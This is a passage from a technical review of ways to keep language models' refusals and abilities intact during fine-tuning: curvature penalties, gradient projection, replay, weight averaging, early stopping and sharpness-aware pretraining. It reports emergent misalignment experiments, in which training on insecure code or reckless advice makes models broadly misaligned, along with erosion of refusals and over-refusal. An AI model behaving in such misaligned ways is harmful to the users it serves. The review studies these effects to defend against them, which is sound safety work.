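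The edit also removed most of the recitation of memorized text from a one-billion-weight version of OLMo-2. In an image model trained with some deliberately wrong labels, the same kind of edit reduced the share of those wrong labels that the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%.

The deleted directions weren't completely flat, since deleting them raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, or about 0.18 in loss per token. A comparison edit that deleted each matrix's weakest singular directions, without measuring curvature, suppressed recitation in the 7B model about as well. Deleting a component is also a much larger change than most fine-tuning would make. CrispEdit left such directions open to change without lowering Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score in the ZsRE test.

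The results still undermine the assumption that flat directions are unused. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the deleted components contained memorised sums or a precise mechanism for arithmetic, since either could be used rarely enough to look flat. The average loss alone doesn't show whether a direction is unused or whether a few texts depend on it heavily.

### One example in ten thousand

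Suppose a behaviour occurs in one of 10,000 reference examples and depends on a direction that no other example uses. On that example, the curvature along the direction is 100. The average curvature is then

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 100 + \frac{9{,}999}{10{,}000}\times 0 = 0.01 .$$

A second direction has a curvature of 1 on every example, so its average is 1. A projection would block the second direction long before the first. A step of 0.2 in the second direction raises the loss by 0.02 on every example. The same step in the first direction raises the average loss by only 0.0002 but raises the loss on the rare example by 2, which would reduce the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to about 0.12.

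Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, because a set of 100,000 examples would contain about ten cases of the behaviour and the average would still be 0.01. Damage to many rare behaviours can also add up. If 1,000 of the original examples each depended on a separate direction of this kind, a step of 0.2 along every one of those directions would ruin a tenth of the reference set, even though each one looked flat.

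K-FAC can make the problem much worse, because it averages inputs and output gradients separately. Treat each example as a single token, and suppose the rare behaviour appears in one of every 10,000 examples. Its input and gradient both have a squared size of 10 along the relevant directions, and both are zero on all other examples. The two averages are each 0.001, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as $0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001$. The true average of the product is 0.01, which is 10,000 times higher. EK-FAC would correct this if its directions matched those of the rare behaviour. In the results of Merullo and colleagues, the same effect could make recitation look flatter than it is.

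EWC has a related problem when it averages Fisher values over successive tasks. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) points out that a weight vital to one batch of data gets a lower average if the next batch doesn't depend on it. Adding the values instead keeps the penalty on that weight at full strength. However, sums rank the weights in the same order as averages, so adding wouldn't help a method that protects only the few highest-ranked weights.

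Training itself has a similar bias. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), frequent patterns produce strong, consistent gradients, while rare facts produce sparse, noisy ones. A model may therefore learn rare facts only weakly, and curvature-based fine-tuning may then fail to protect them.

### Confident refusals

The Fisher value for a refusal is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of refusing, so its most reliable refusals may receive the least protection. The direct evidence for this effect comes from image classifiers. Liu and Chang also examined Memory Aware Synapses, an alternative that measures how much each weight affects the output scores instead of the loss. It keeps protecting weights when the model is confident, but it can also assign great importance to a strongly negative score that hardly affects the answer.

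The effect may be modest for the first words of a refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that the probability of beginning with a refusal ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 across five aligned models. Over that range, $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 to 0.07, a factor of about three. The words that follow could be much more predictable. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information".

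The wording of the reference answers also matters, at least for the empirical Fisher. Zhang and colleagues computed gradients for Llama-3-8B's output layer on four harmful prompts. The gradient's size was 58.6 when the answer was a fixed refusal, 54.4 when it was an arbitrary fixed sentence and 7.3 when it was a natural safe response written for each prompt. The empirical Fisher uses squared gradients, and squaring these sizes makes the value for the fixed refusal about 64 times that for the natural responses, but only slightly larger than that for the arbitrary sentence. An empirical Fisher could therefore give weights high importance just because the model assigns low probability to the wording of the reference answers.

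For refusals in language models, the claim about confidence still rests on argument, since none of these studies compared how well a Fisher penalty protects confident refusals with how well it protects hesitant ones.

### Small changes in loss and large changes in behaviour

A language model's loss is usually an average over tokens, but a few tokens can determine the rest of an answer. If the probability of refusing falls from 0.99 to 0.5 at the first token, the KL divergence at that token is about 0.64. If nothing else changes, the average over a 200-token answer is only 0.003 per token. The later tokens may show no change because the refusal's opening words are already in the reference text, even when the model would no longer write them.

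Evidence for this problem comes from methods that don't use curvature. *LookAhead Tuning* (2025) found that models stayed safer after fine-tuning when the first few tokens of their answers to harmful prompts changed less. *HeadEdit* (2026) altered only the first token's prediction and changed how models behaved throughout their answers. In one example, Gemma correctly answered "Afghanistan" but switched to "Russia" when the user challenged it. After the edit, it kept the right answer. The text after the first token in the edited answers remained fairly predictable to the original models, with a perplexity below 2.51 in every setting.

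Models with similar perplexity can also behave very differently, so checking that perplexity stays within a limit reveals little about which behaviours have changed. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) compared ways of stopping Llama-3.1-8B from giving sexist answers when instructed to. When perplexity could rise by at most 15%, the model avoided such answers 82.5% of the time with a weight edit, but only 12.5% of the time with a method that steers its internal activity.

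Small errors can also build up over a long answer. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens, all of which must be right, and each is correct with probability 0.9999. The whole solution is correct about 95% of the time. If the probability falls to 0.999, the loss rises by only 0.0009 per token, but the success rate drops to 61%. These figures are only illustrative, because they assume that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them.

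### Faults in the original model

A method that preserves the original model's outputs will also preserve its mistakes. The clearest case is training that rewards good answers while penalising KL divergence from a reference model. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) gives the standard solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta U(y)}}{Z},$$

where $U(y)$ is the reward for output $y$, a larger $\beta$ means a weaker pull towards the reference model, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The reference model's probability multiplies the result, so a fault that starts out more common stays more common under the same training. If training multiplies the odds of refusing by ten, a model that answered 6% of harmful prompts will still answer 0.63%, and one that answered 1% will answer 0.10%.

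*BA-DPO* (2026) gives a small example of a fault carried over from the reference model. Its method removes biases that a model learns from human preferences, but measures their removal relative to the reference model. The reference model signed texts with a woman's name 46.5% of the time, and the corrected model did so 49% of the time instead of 50%. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a more serious failure in reinforcement learning, where a model trained with a KL penalty could still settle on bad shortcuts if the reference model already used them. A very strong penalty hindered all changes alike.

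These results come from direct KL penalties. They should also apply to Fisher penalties and projections as long as the changes are small, but no curvature study covered here tests this. One response is to leave out prompts that the original model handles badly, and another is to start from a better model. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that researchers have neglected the choice of reference model.

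### When a safety change needs protected directions

Projection works only if training can improve safety without moving in the blocked directions. If 85% of the squared length of the safety gradient lies in those directions, a projected step reduces the safety loss by only 15% as much, to first order, as an unprojected step with the same learning rate. A developer could train for longer or take larger steps, but the quadratic approximation becomes less reliable as the weights move further.

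Some evidence suggests that safety and other abilities share directions. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the weight changes from useful, harmful and safety training in pairs. The harmful and safety changes were never the most similar pair and were sometimes the least similar. If both acted mainly on a separate safety mechanism, we would expect them to be the most similar.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in three models, a small set of directions contained 82–89% of the squared gradient from harmful prompts. For 70–84% of the harmless prompts that the models wrongly refused, the pull towards refusal through those directions outweighed the estimated effect of the rest of the update. If a developer added such prompts to the reference set, a projection might have to block some of the directions that teach the model to refuse. However, the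 estimates correlated only weakly (0.24 to 0.37) with what happened after a real training step.

So far there are only arguments about whether the conflict is severe enough to make a curvature method fail. A direct test would measure how much of a safety gradient remains after projecting out the sharp directions of a capability loss.

### Mixed reference sets and separate tests

A developer can give a rare behaviour more weight by including more examples of it. In the earlier calculation, the rare direction would reach an average curvature of 1 if its examples made up 1% of the reference set. With K-FAC, they would have to make up 10%, because K-FAC multiplies two averages and both shrink as the examples' share falls. Estimating separate factors for each kind of text and adding the results, $\sum_k w_k A_k \otimes S_k$, would avoid the second reduction, but the eigenvectors of the sum are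 no longer easy to compute from the factors.

Research on model compression gives some support for using mixed reference data, since compression also relies on a small set of texts to decide what to preserve. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025) found that the source, format and language of these texts affected which abilities survived in LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) concludes that the set needs both predictable and surprising text, because no single level of predictability supports every ability. Its method has the model write maths problems, then selects varied ones within a set range of perplexity. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) chooses examples that match the behaviour to be preserved, including cases near the boundary between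 questions that can and cannot be answered. For safety, the equivalent might be pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless.

Generic harmless text may be a poor substitute for such pairs. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) trained Llama 2 on harmful prompts together with harmless examples. Refusals of harmless requests rose sharply when those examples were ordinary Alpaca instructions, but were much lower when they were harmless material extracted from the harmful prompts. Because the examples were used as training data, the result supports choosing closely matched text but does not show that such text would work equally well for estimating curvature.

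Adding more kinds of text to the reference data also adds directions to protect, which leaves less room for the safety change. The developer still has to decide how much each behaviour matters. Setting a separate damage limit for each kind of text would at least prevent an average from hiding a large drop in performance on one of them.

Tests of the finished model should include behaviours that the reference set represents poorly, such as recalling rare facts, doing exact arithmetic and writing long answers. They should also include harmless prompts, because a good score on harmful ones doesn't show that the model refuses selectively. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that a model that refuses everything would satisfy every safety measure in its experiments.

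## Comparison with methods that need no curvature estimate

A developer can limit side effects without measuring curvature, for example by making smaller weight updates or by mixing earlier training data with the new data. Estimating curvature makes sense only if it works better than these methods for similar effort.

### Moving a shorter distance

The cheapest option is to change the weights less, using a lower learning rate, early stopping or weight averaging. Weight averaging mixes the original weights $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

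$$\theta = (1-f)\,\theta_0 + f\,\theta_1 .$$

The quadratic approximation shows why moving only part of the way to the fine-tuned weights can work. Suppose the old loss is quadratic with its minimum at $\theta_0$, and the new loss is quadratic with its minimum at $\theta_1$. Moving a fraction $f$ of the way from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ gives $1-(1-f)^2$ of the improvement on the new task and causes $f^2$ of the damage to the old one. Stopping halfway therefore gives 75% of the improvement for 25% of the damage. This holds for any curvatures, so the developer doesn't need to estimate them. A curvature method has to beat this trade-off as well as full-strength fine-tuning.

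In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) show how much these choices matter for preserving refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. The table gives attack success rates, measured by searching for refusal keywords, and scores out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following.

| Method | Uses safety data | Dolly: attack success | Dolly: MT-Bench | Alpaca: attack success | Alpaca: MT-Bench |
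|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | no | 16.0 | 4.46 | 18.5 | 4.98 |
| Uniform pull towards original weights | no | 14.4 | 3.81 | 18.5 | 4.13 |
| Tuned learning rate, batch size and steps | no | 4.6 | 4.89 | 8.1 | 4.67 |
| Running average of weights | no | 2.7 | 4.33 | 3.1 | 5.38 |
| Replay of safety examples | yes | 4.8 | 4.30 | 9.8 | 4.97 |
| A-GEM | yes | 0.6 | 3.81 | 2.3 | 4.16 |

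Better training settings cut attack success by more than half without any safety data. A-GEM, which removes the part of each update that conflicts with a gradient from stored safety examples, preserved refusals best, but the model learned the new task less well. On a smaller Qwen model, the running average cut attack success from 63.5% to 3.1% on direct requests, but only from 83.1% to 70.6% on disguised ones.

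It isn't clear why the running average works so well. The published formula is

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t ,$$

and the best trade-off came with $\eta = 0.25$. Each step therefore cuts the original weights' share to a quarter, leaving about one part in a million after ten steps. Such an average would hardly differ from the latest weights. The results would make more sense if the code mixed in the original weights at every step, which is closer to how Kim and colleagues describe the method in words.

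They did not test a curvature method, but their results suggest that comparing one with a single, untuned fine-tuning run could be misleading, because a lower learning rate might account for much of its apparent benefit.

### First-order projection during safety training

Sun and colleagues tested several of these alternatives while training models to refuse. Their own method, OGPSA (Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment), is the gradient projection discussed earlier, which uses the slope of the reference losses instead of their curvature. In detail, it works as follows:

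1. Every few steps, take a small batch from each reference set and compute the gradient of its loss. The main experiments used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
2. Convert these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, u_2$, dropping any gradient that nearly repeats another.
3. At every step, compute the safety gradient $g$ and remove its components along those vectors: $\tilde g = g - \sum_j (u_j^\top g)\,u_j$.
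4. Update the weights using $\tilde g$.

If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the only reference gradient points along the first weight's axis, the projected gradient is (0, 4). To first order, a small step along it leaves the reference loss unchanged. Sun and colleagues prove that no other direction with this property reduces the safety loss faster. Unlike A-GEM, OGPSA removes the component along the reference gradient even when the safety step would lower the reference loss.

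Although OGPSA doesn't estimate curvature, it resembles the methods that do. An empirical Fisher matrix built from only its two reference gradients would have curvature only in the directions they span, and those are exactly the directions OGPSA blocks. CrispEdit and CurvDelta use far richer curvature estimates and block many more directions.

The next table shows the results of training first on example refusals and then on preference pairs. Safety is the average score on four tests of harmful prompts. The alignment tax is the drop in the average score on six tests of knowledge, truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness. Both averages come from the published scores for individual tests.

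| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: safety | Qwen2.5-7B: tax | Llama-3.1-8B: safety | Llama-3.1-8B: tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.8 | – | 62.7 | – |
| Ordinary training | 88.4 | 5.1 | 79.7 | 6.3 |
| Weight averaging | 77.6 | 2.4 | 72.7 | 1.1 |
| LoRA | 89.2 | 14.1 | 80.1 | 16.6 |
| Replay of general data | 73.7 | 2.9 | 69.2 | 1.3 |
| OGPSA | 87.8 | 1.9 | 80.0 | 1.4 |

OGPSA kept almost all of the safety gain and removed 63% of the tax for Qwen and 77% for Llama. Weight averaging left Llama with a slightly lower tax but lost about 40% of the safety gain. LoRA's high tax may partly reflect its learning rate, which was 100 times that of full fine-tuning.

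The replay comparison is less fair. Sun and colleagues mixed 10,000 general examples with 10,000 safety examples, but the general ones were much longer and made up 84% of the text in the refusal stage. A smaller share of general text might have preserved more of the safety gain.

The paper's headline measure, average gain, can also mislead, because it averages the percentage change on each test and so gives heavy weight to tests with tiny starting scores. When Qwen was trained only on example refusals, OGPSA raised the average gain from 33.9% to 39.1%. SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, contributed 8.5 points by rising from 0.79 to 3.61. Without SimpleQA, ordinary training would have had the higher average gain. The plain averages in the table don't have this problem.

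For the same refusal training, the tax was 3.3 points with the ordinary method, 2.4 with GPM (an earlier projection method) and 1.2 with OGPSA. Sun and colleagues cite EWC but do not test it, so their experiment can't show whether EWC's Fisher penalty would have done better.

It is also hard to predict which abilities a reference gradient will protect. Qwen's SimpleQA score after refusal training was 1.16 when the only reference data were helpful answers. The score was 3.44 when 200 school maths problems were used instead, nearly as high as with both of the usual reference sets.

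### Replay against low-curvature updates

Replay trains on old examples alongside the new ones. It measures the old loss at the current weights, so it never goes out of date and doesn't rely on a quadratic approximation. But like a curvature estimate, it can fail to protect behaviour that the old examples don't cover.

Xiao and colleagues compared replay with CurvDelta, which confines updates to low-curvature directions, and used the same 256 web texts for both. The overall score averages two tests of the new task and three of general knowledge.

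| Model and task | Replay: new task | Replay: knowledge | Replay: overall | CurvDelta: new task | CurvDelta: knowledge | CurvDelta: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 36.6 | 42.5 | 40.2 | 34.7 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.6 | 40.5 | 44.4 | 42.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B, maths | 21.6 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 22.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B, code | 19.1 | 23.1 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 23.7 | 22.1 |

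CurvDelta did better in three of the four cases, but most of its advantage comes from Gemma's maths training, where replay preserved less knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning (14.4 against 18.1). With only 256 texts to replay alongside about 100,000 maths examples, the model may have memorised the texts without keeping the broader knowledge they represent. Giving both methods the same texts is fair in one sense, but a developer with access to web text could replay fresh examples. K-FAC would probably gain less from more text, since CrispEdit preserved maths scores with only 50 samples.

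The same experiments include OPLoRA, which keeps a LoRA update away from the strongest singular directions of the original weights. It needs neither reference data nor a curvature estimate. CurvLoRA, the low-rank version of CurvDelta, scored 0.2 to 0.7 points higher overall in all four cases, so measuring curvature seems to have helped a little each time.

For preserving refusals, the direct evidence favours replay, a form of which did better than EWC in the tests by Alssum and colleagues.

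### Defences against emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that narrow training can cause, is a severe test of these methods. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They compared several defences, including:

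- **KL penalty.** This adds $\lambda D_{\text{KL}}$ to the training loss, where the divergence is between the outputs of the original and trained models on the new training data.
- **Feature-space penalty (LDIFS).** This penalises the squared distance between the two models' internal activations, measured at every fifth layer.
- **Data mixing.** This adds 5% of harmless general examples, chosen either at random or by a score.

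The score for choosing an example compares its loss under deliberately misaligned models, $\ell_{\text{mis}}$, with its loss under the aligned model, $\ell_{\text{al}}$:

$$s = \frac{\ell_{\text{mis}} - \ell_{\text{al}}}{\ell_{\text{al}} + \epsilon}.$$

A high score means that misalignment makes the answer much less likely, so training on that answer should push against misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues also removed refusals from the selected examples, because too many refusals made the model's ordinary answers less coherent. The table shows results averaged over the four training sets.

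| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Incoherent answers to general questions (%) | Misaligned answers on the training topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| Feature-space penalty | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Random data mixing | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Selected data mixing | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The last column shows how well the model learned from the narrow data. The KL penalty nearly eliminated general misalignment but, unlike selected data mixing, slowed this learning.

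A similar problem appeared when the model had to learn a harmless task, arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped. It reached 30% to 38% accuracy with ordinary training but at most 1% with the KL penalty. On another harmless task, answering questions in Faroese, the penalty slightly improved its score, from 41.6% to 44.6%. Most of these scores come from single runs.

The penalty failed on swapped arithmetic because it applied to the outputs that training had to change. A developer could instead compute the KL divergence on a separate reference set. A Fisher penalty approximates that divergence, so computing it directly would give the same kind of protection without the approximation error, but would require processing reference text throughout training.

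Early stopping can also work, depending on the data. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies in both training runs. Three others did so in one run.

For each of these seven runs, they looked for the last checkpoint with no statistically significant difference from the secure-code copy. By then, the model had learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 90% in five of the runs. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the model was unaffected. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

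OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give access to checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o with 3% of the default learning rate instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

Reckless medical advice was much harder to handle. Training on it made all 12 models misaligned, and early stopping never prevented this while keeping 90% of task performance. Early stopping relies on the task improving before the damage appears, so it can't help much when they happen together. A projection might still separate them if they depend on different directions, but this experiment didn't test one.

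### Reducing sensitivity before fine-tuning

Developers who control pretraining can also make a model less sensitive to later changes. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes each gradient a short distance uphill from the current weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert}\right).$$

Sharpness-aware minimization favours weights for which nearby weight settings also have a low loss. It doesn't require a stored curvature matrix, but it needs two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation.

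Watts and colleagues pretrained a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on code. At the same loss on code, the loss on general text rose by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by about 0.1 after pretraining with SAM. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final learning-rate decay also reduced forgetting, even when they made the pretrained model slightly worse.

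To limit the extra computation at a larger scale, they applied SAM to OLMo-2 1B only for a later training stage of 50 billion tokens, after the original four trillion. The loss of general ability after fine-tuning was 31% and 22% smaller than without SAM for two maths datasets and 35% smaller for instruction data, but no smaller for music data. None of these tests involved safety training.

SAM can also complement curvature methods. In the small models, EWC balanced learning and forgetting better after SAM pretraining than after ordinary pretraining. Watts and colleagues also found that the quadratic approximation usually overestimated the damage from real fine-tuning updates. In the CurvLoRA experiment, K-FAC had greatly underestimated the damage, so the direction of the error evidently depends on the model and the method of estimating curvature.

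Another option is to introduce the desired behaviour during pretraining. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) mixed some post-training data into pretraining for models with 135 million and one billion weights. When they later trained the smaller model on music data until it stopped improving, early exposure made almost no difference to its loss immediately afterwards. But after further training on chemistry, models with more early exposure had forgotten less about music. With a fixed amount of music data, splitting it between pretraining and the later music training gave the best retention. The same approach might make refusals more durable, but these experiments used music and general instructions, not safety data.

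### Data, computation and memory

The table compares the requirements for fully fine-tuning a model with eight billion weights, at two bytes per number.

| Method | Old data needed during training | Extra computation | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate or early stopping | no | more steps, or tests of checkpoints | any saved checkpoints |
| Weight averaging | no | very little | 16 GB |
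| Replay | yes | grows with the amount of old text | the old text |
| KL penalty on a reference set | yes | processing reference text with both models | 16 GB |
| First-order projection, two reference sets | yes | regular reference gradients | 32 GB |
| EWC | no | one curvature estimate | 32 GB |
| K-FAC projection | no | one curvature estimate and a projection at every step | depends on how many eigenvectors it keeps |

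Replay usually needs the least storage of these methods. Ten thousand texts of 500 tokens each take up about 20 megabytes, less than a thousandth of what EWC needs. With LoRA, a KL penalty doesn't require a second copy of the model either, because switching off the small added matrices recovers the original.

The computation required depends heavily on the set-up. OGPSA took longer than ordinary training but processed only 11% more text, so the extra time probably comes from computing and projecting large gradients. Replay was slower still, mainly because it processed six times as much text. In Xiao and colleagues' unlearning test, peak memory was 38.4 GB with CurvDelta and 27.5 GB with ordinary fine-tuning.

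All these methods also need tuning. Kaczér and colleagues found that their defences were highly sensitive to settings such as the penalty strength. EWC has the same problem, and a K-FAC projection needs both an energy threshold and a suitable learning rate.

Stored curvature has a clear advantage when the developer can use the old data once but cannot keep it, for example because of a privacy rule or a licence. It is also useful when many teams adapt the same model, since they can all use one estimate. A company could in principle publish its model's weights together with curvature measured on its private safety data.

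This advantage is smaller if the original model can generate replacement data. When Kaczér and colleagues mixed the original model's own answers to harmless prompts into the training data, general misalignment fell from 18.8% to 1.9%. A developer without the old data also can't re-estimate curvature on it after training has moved the weights.
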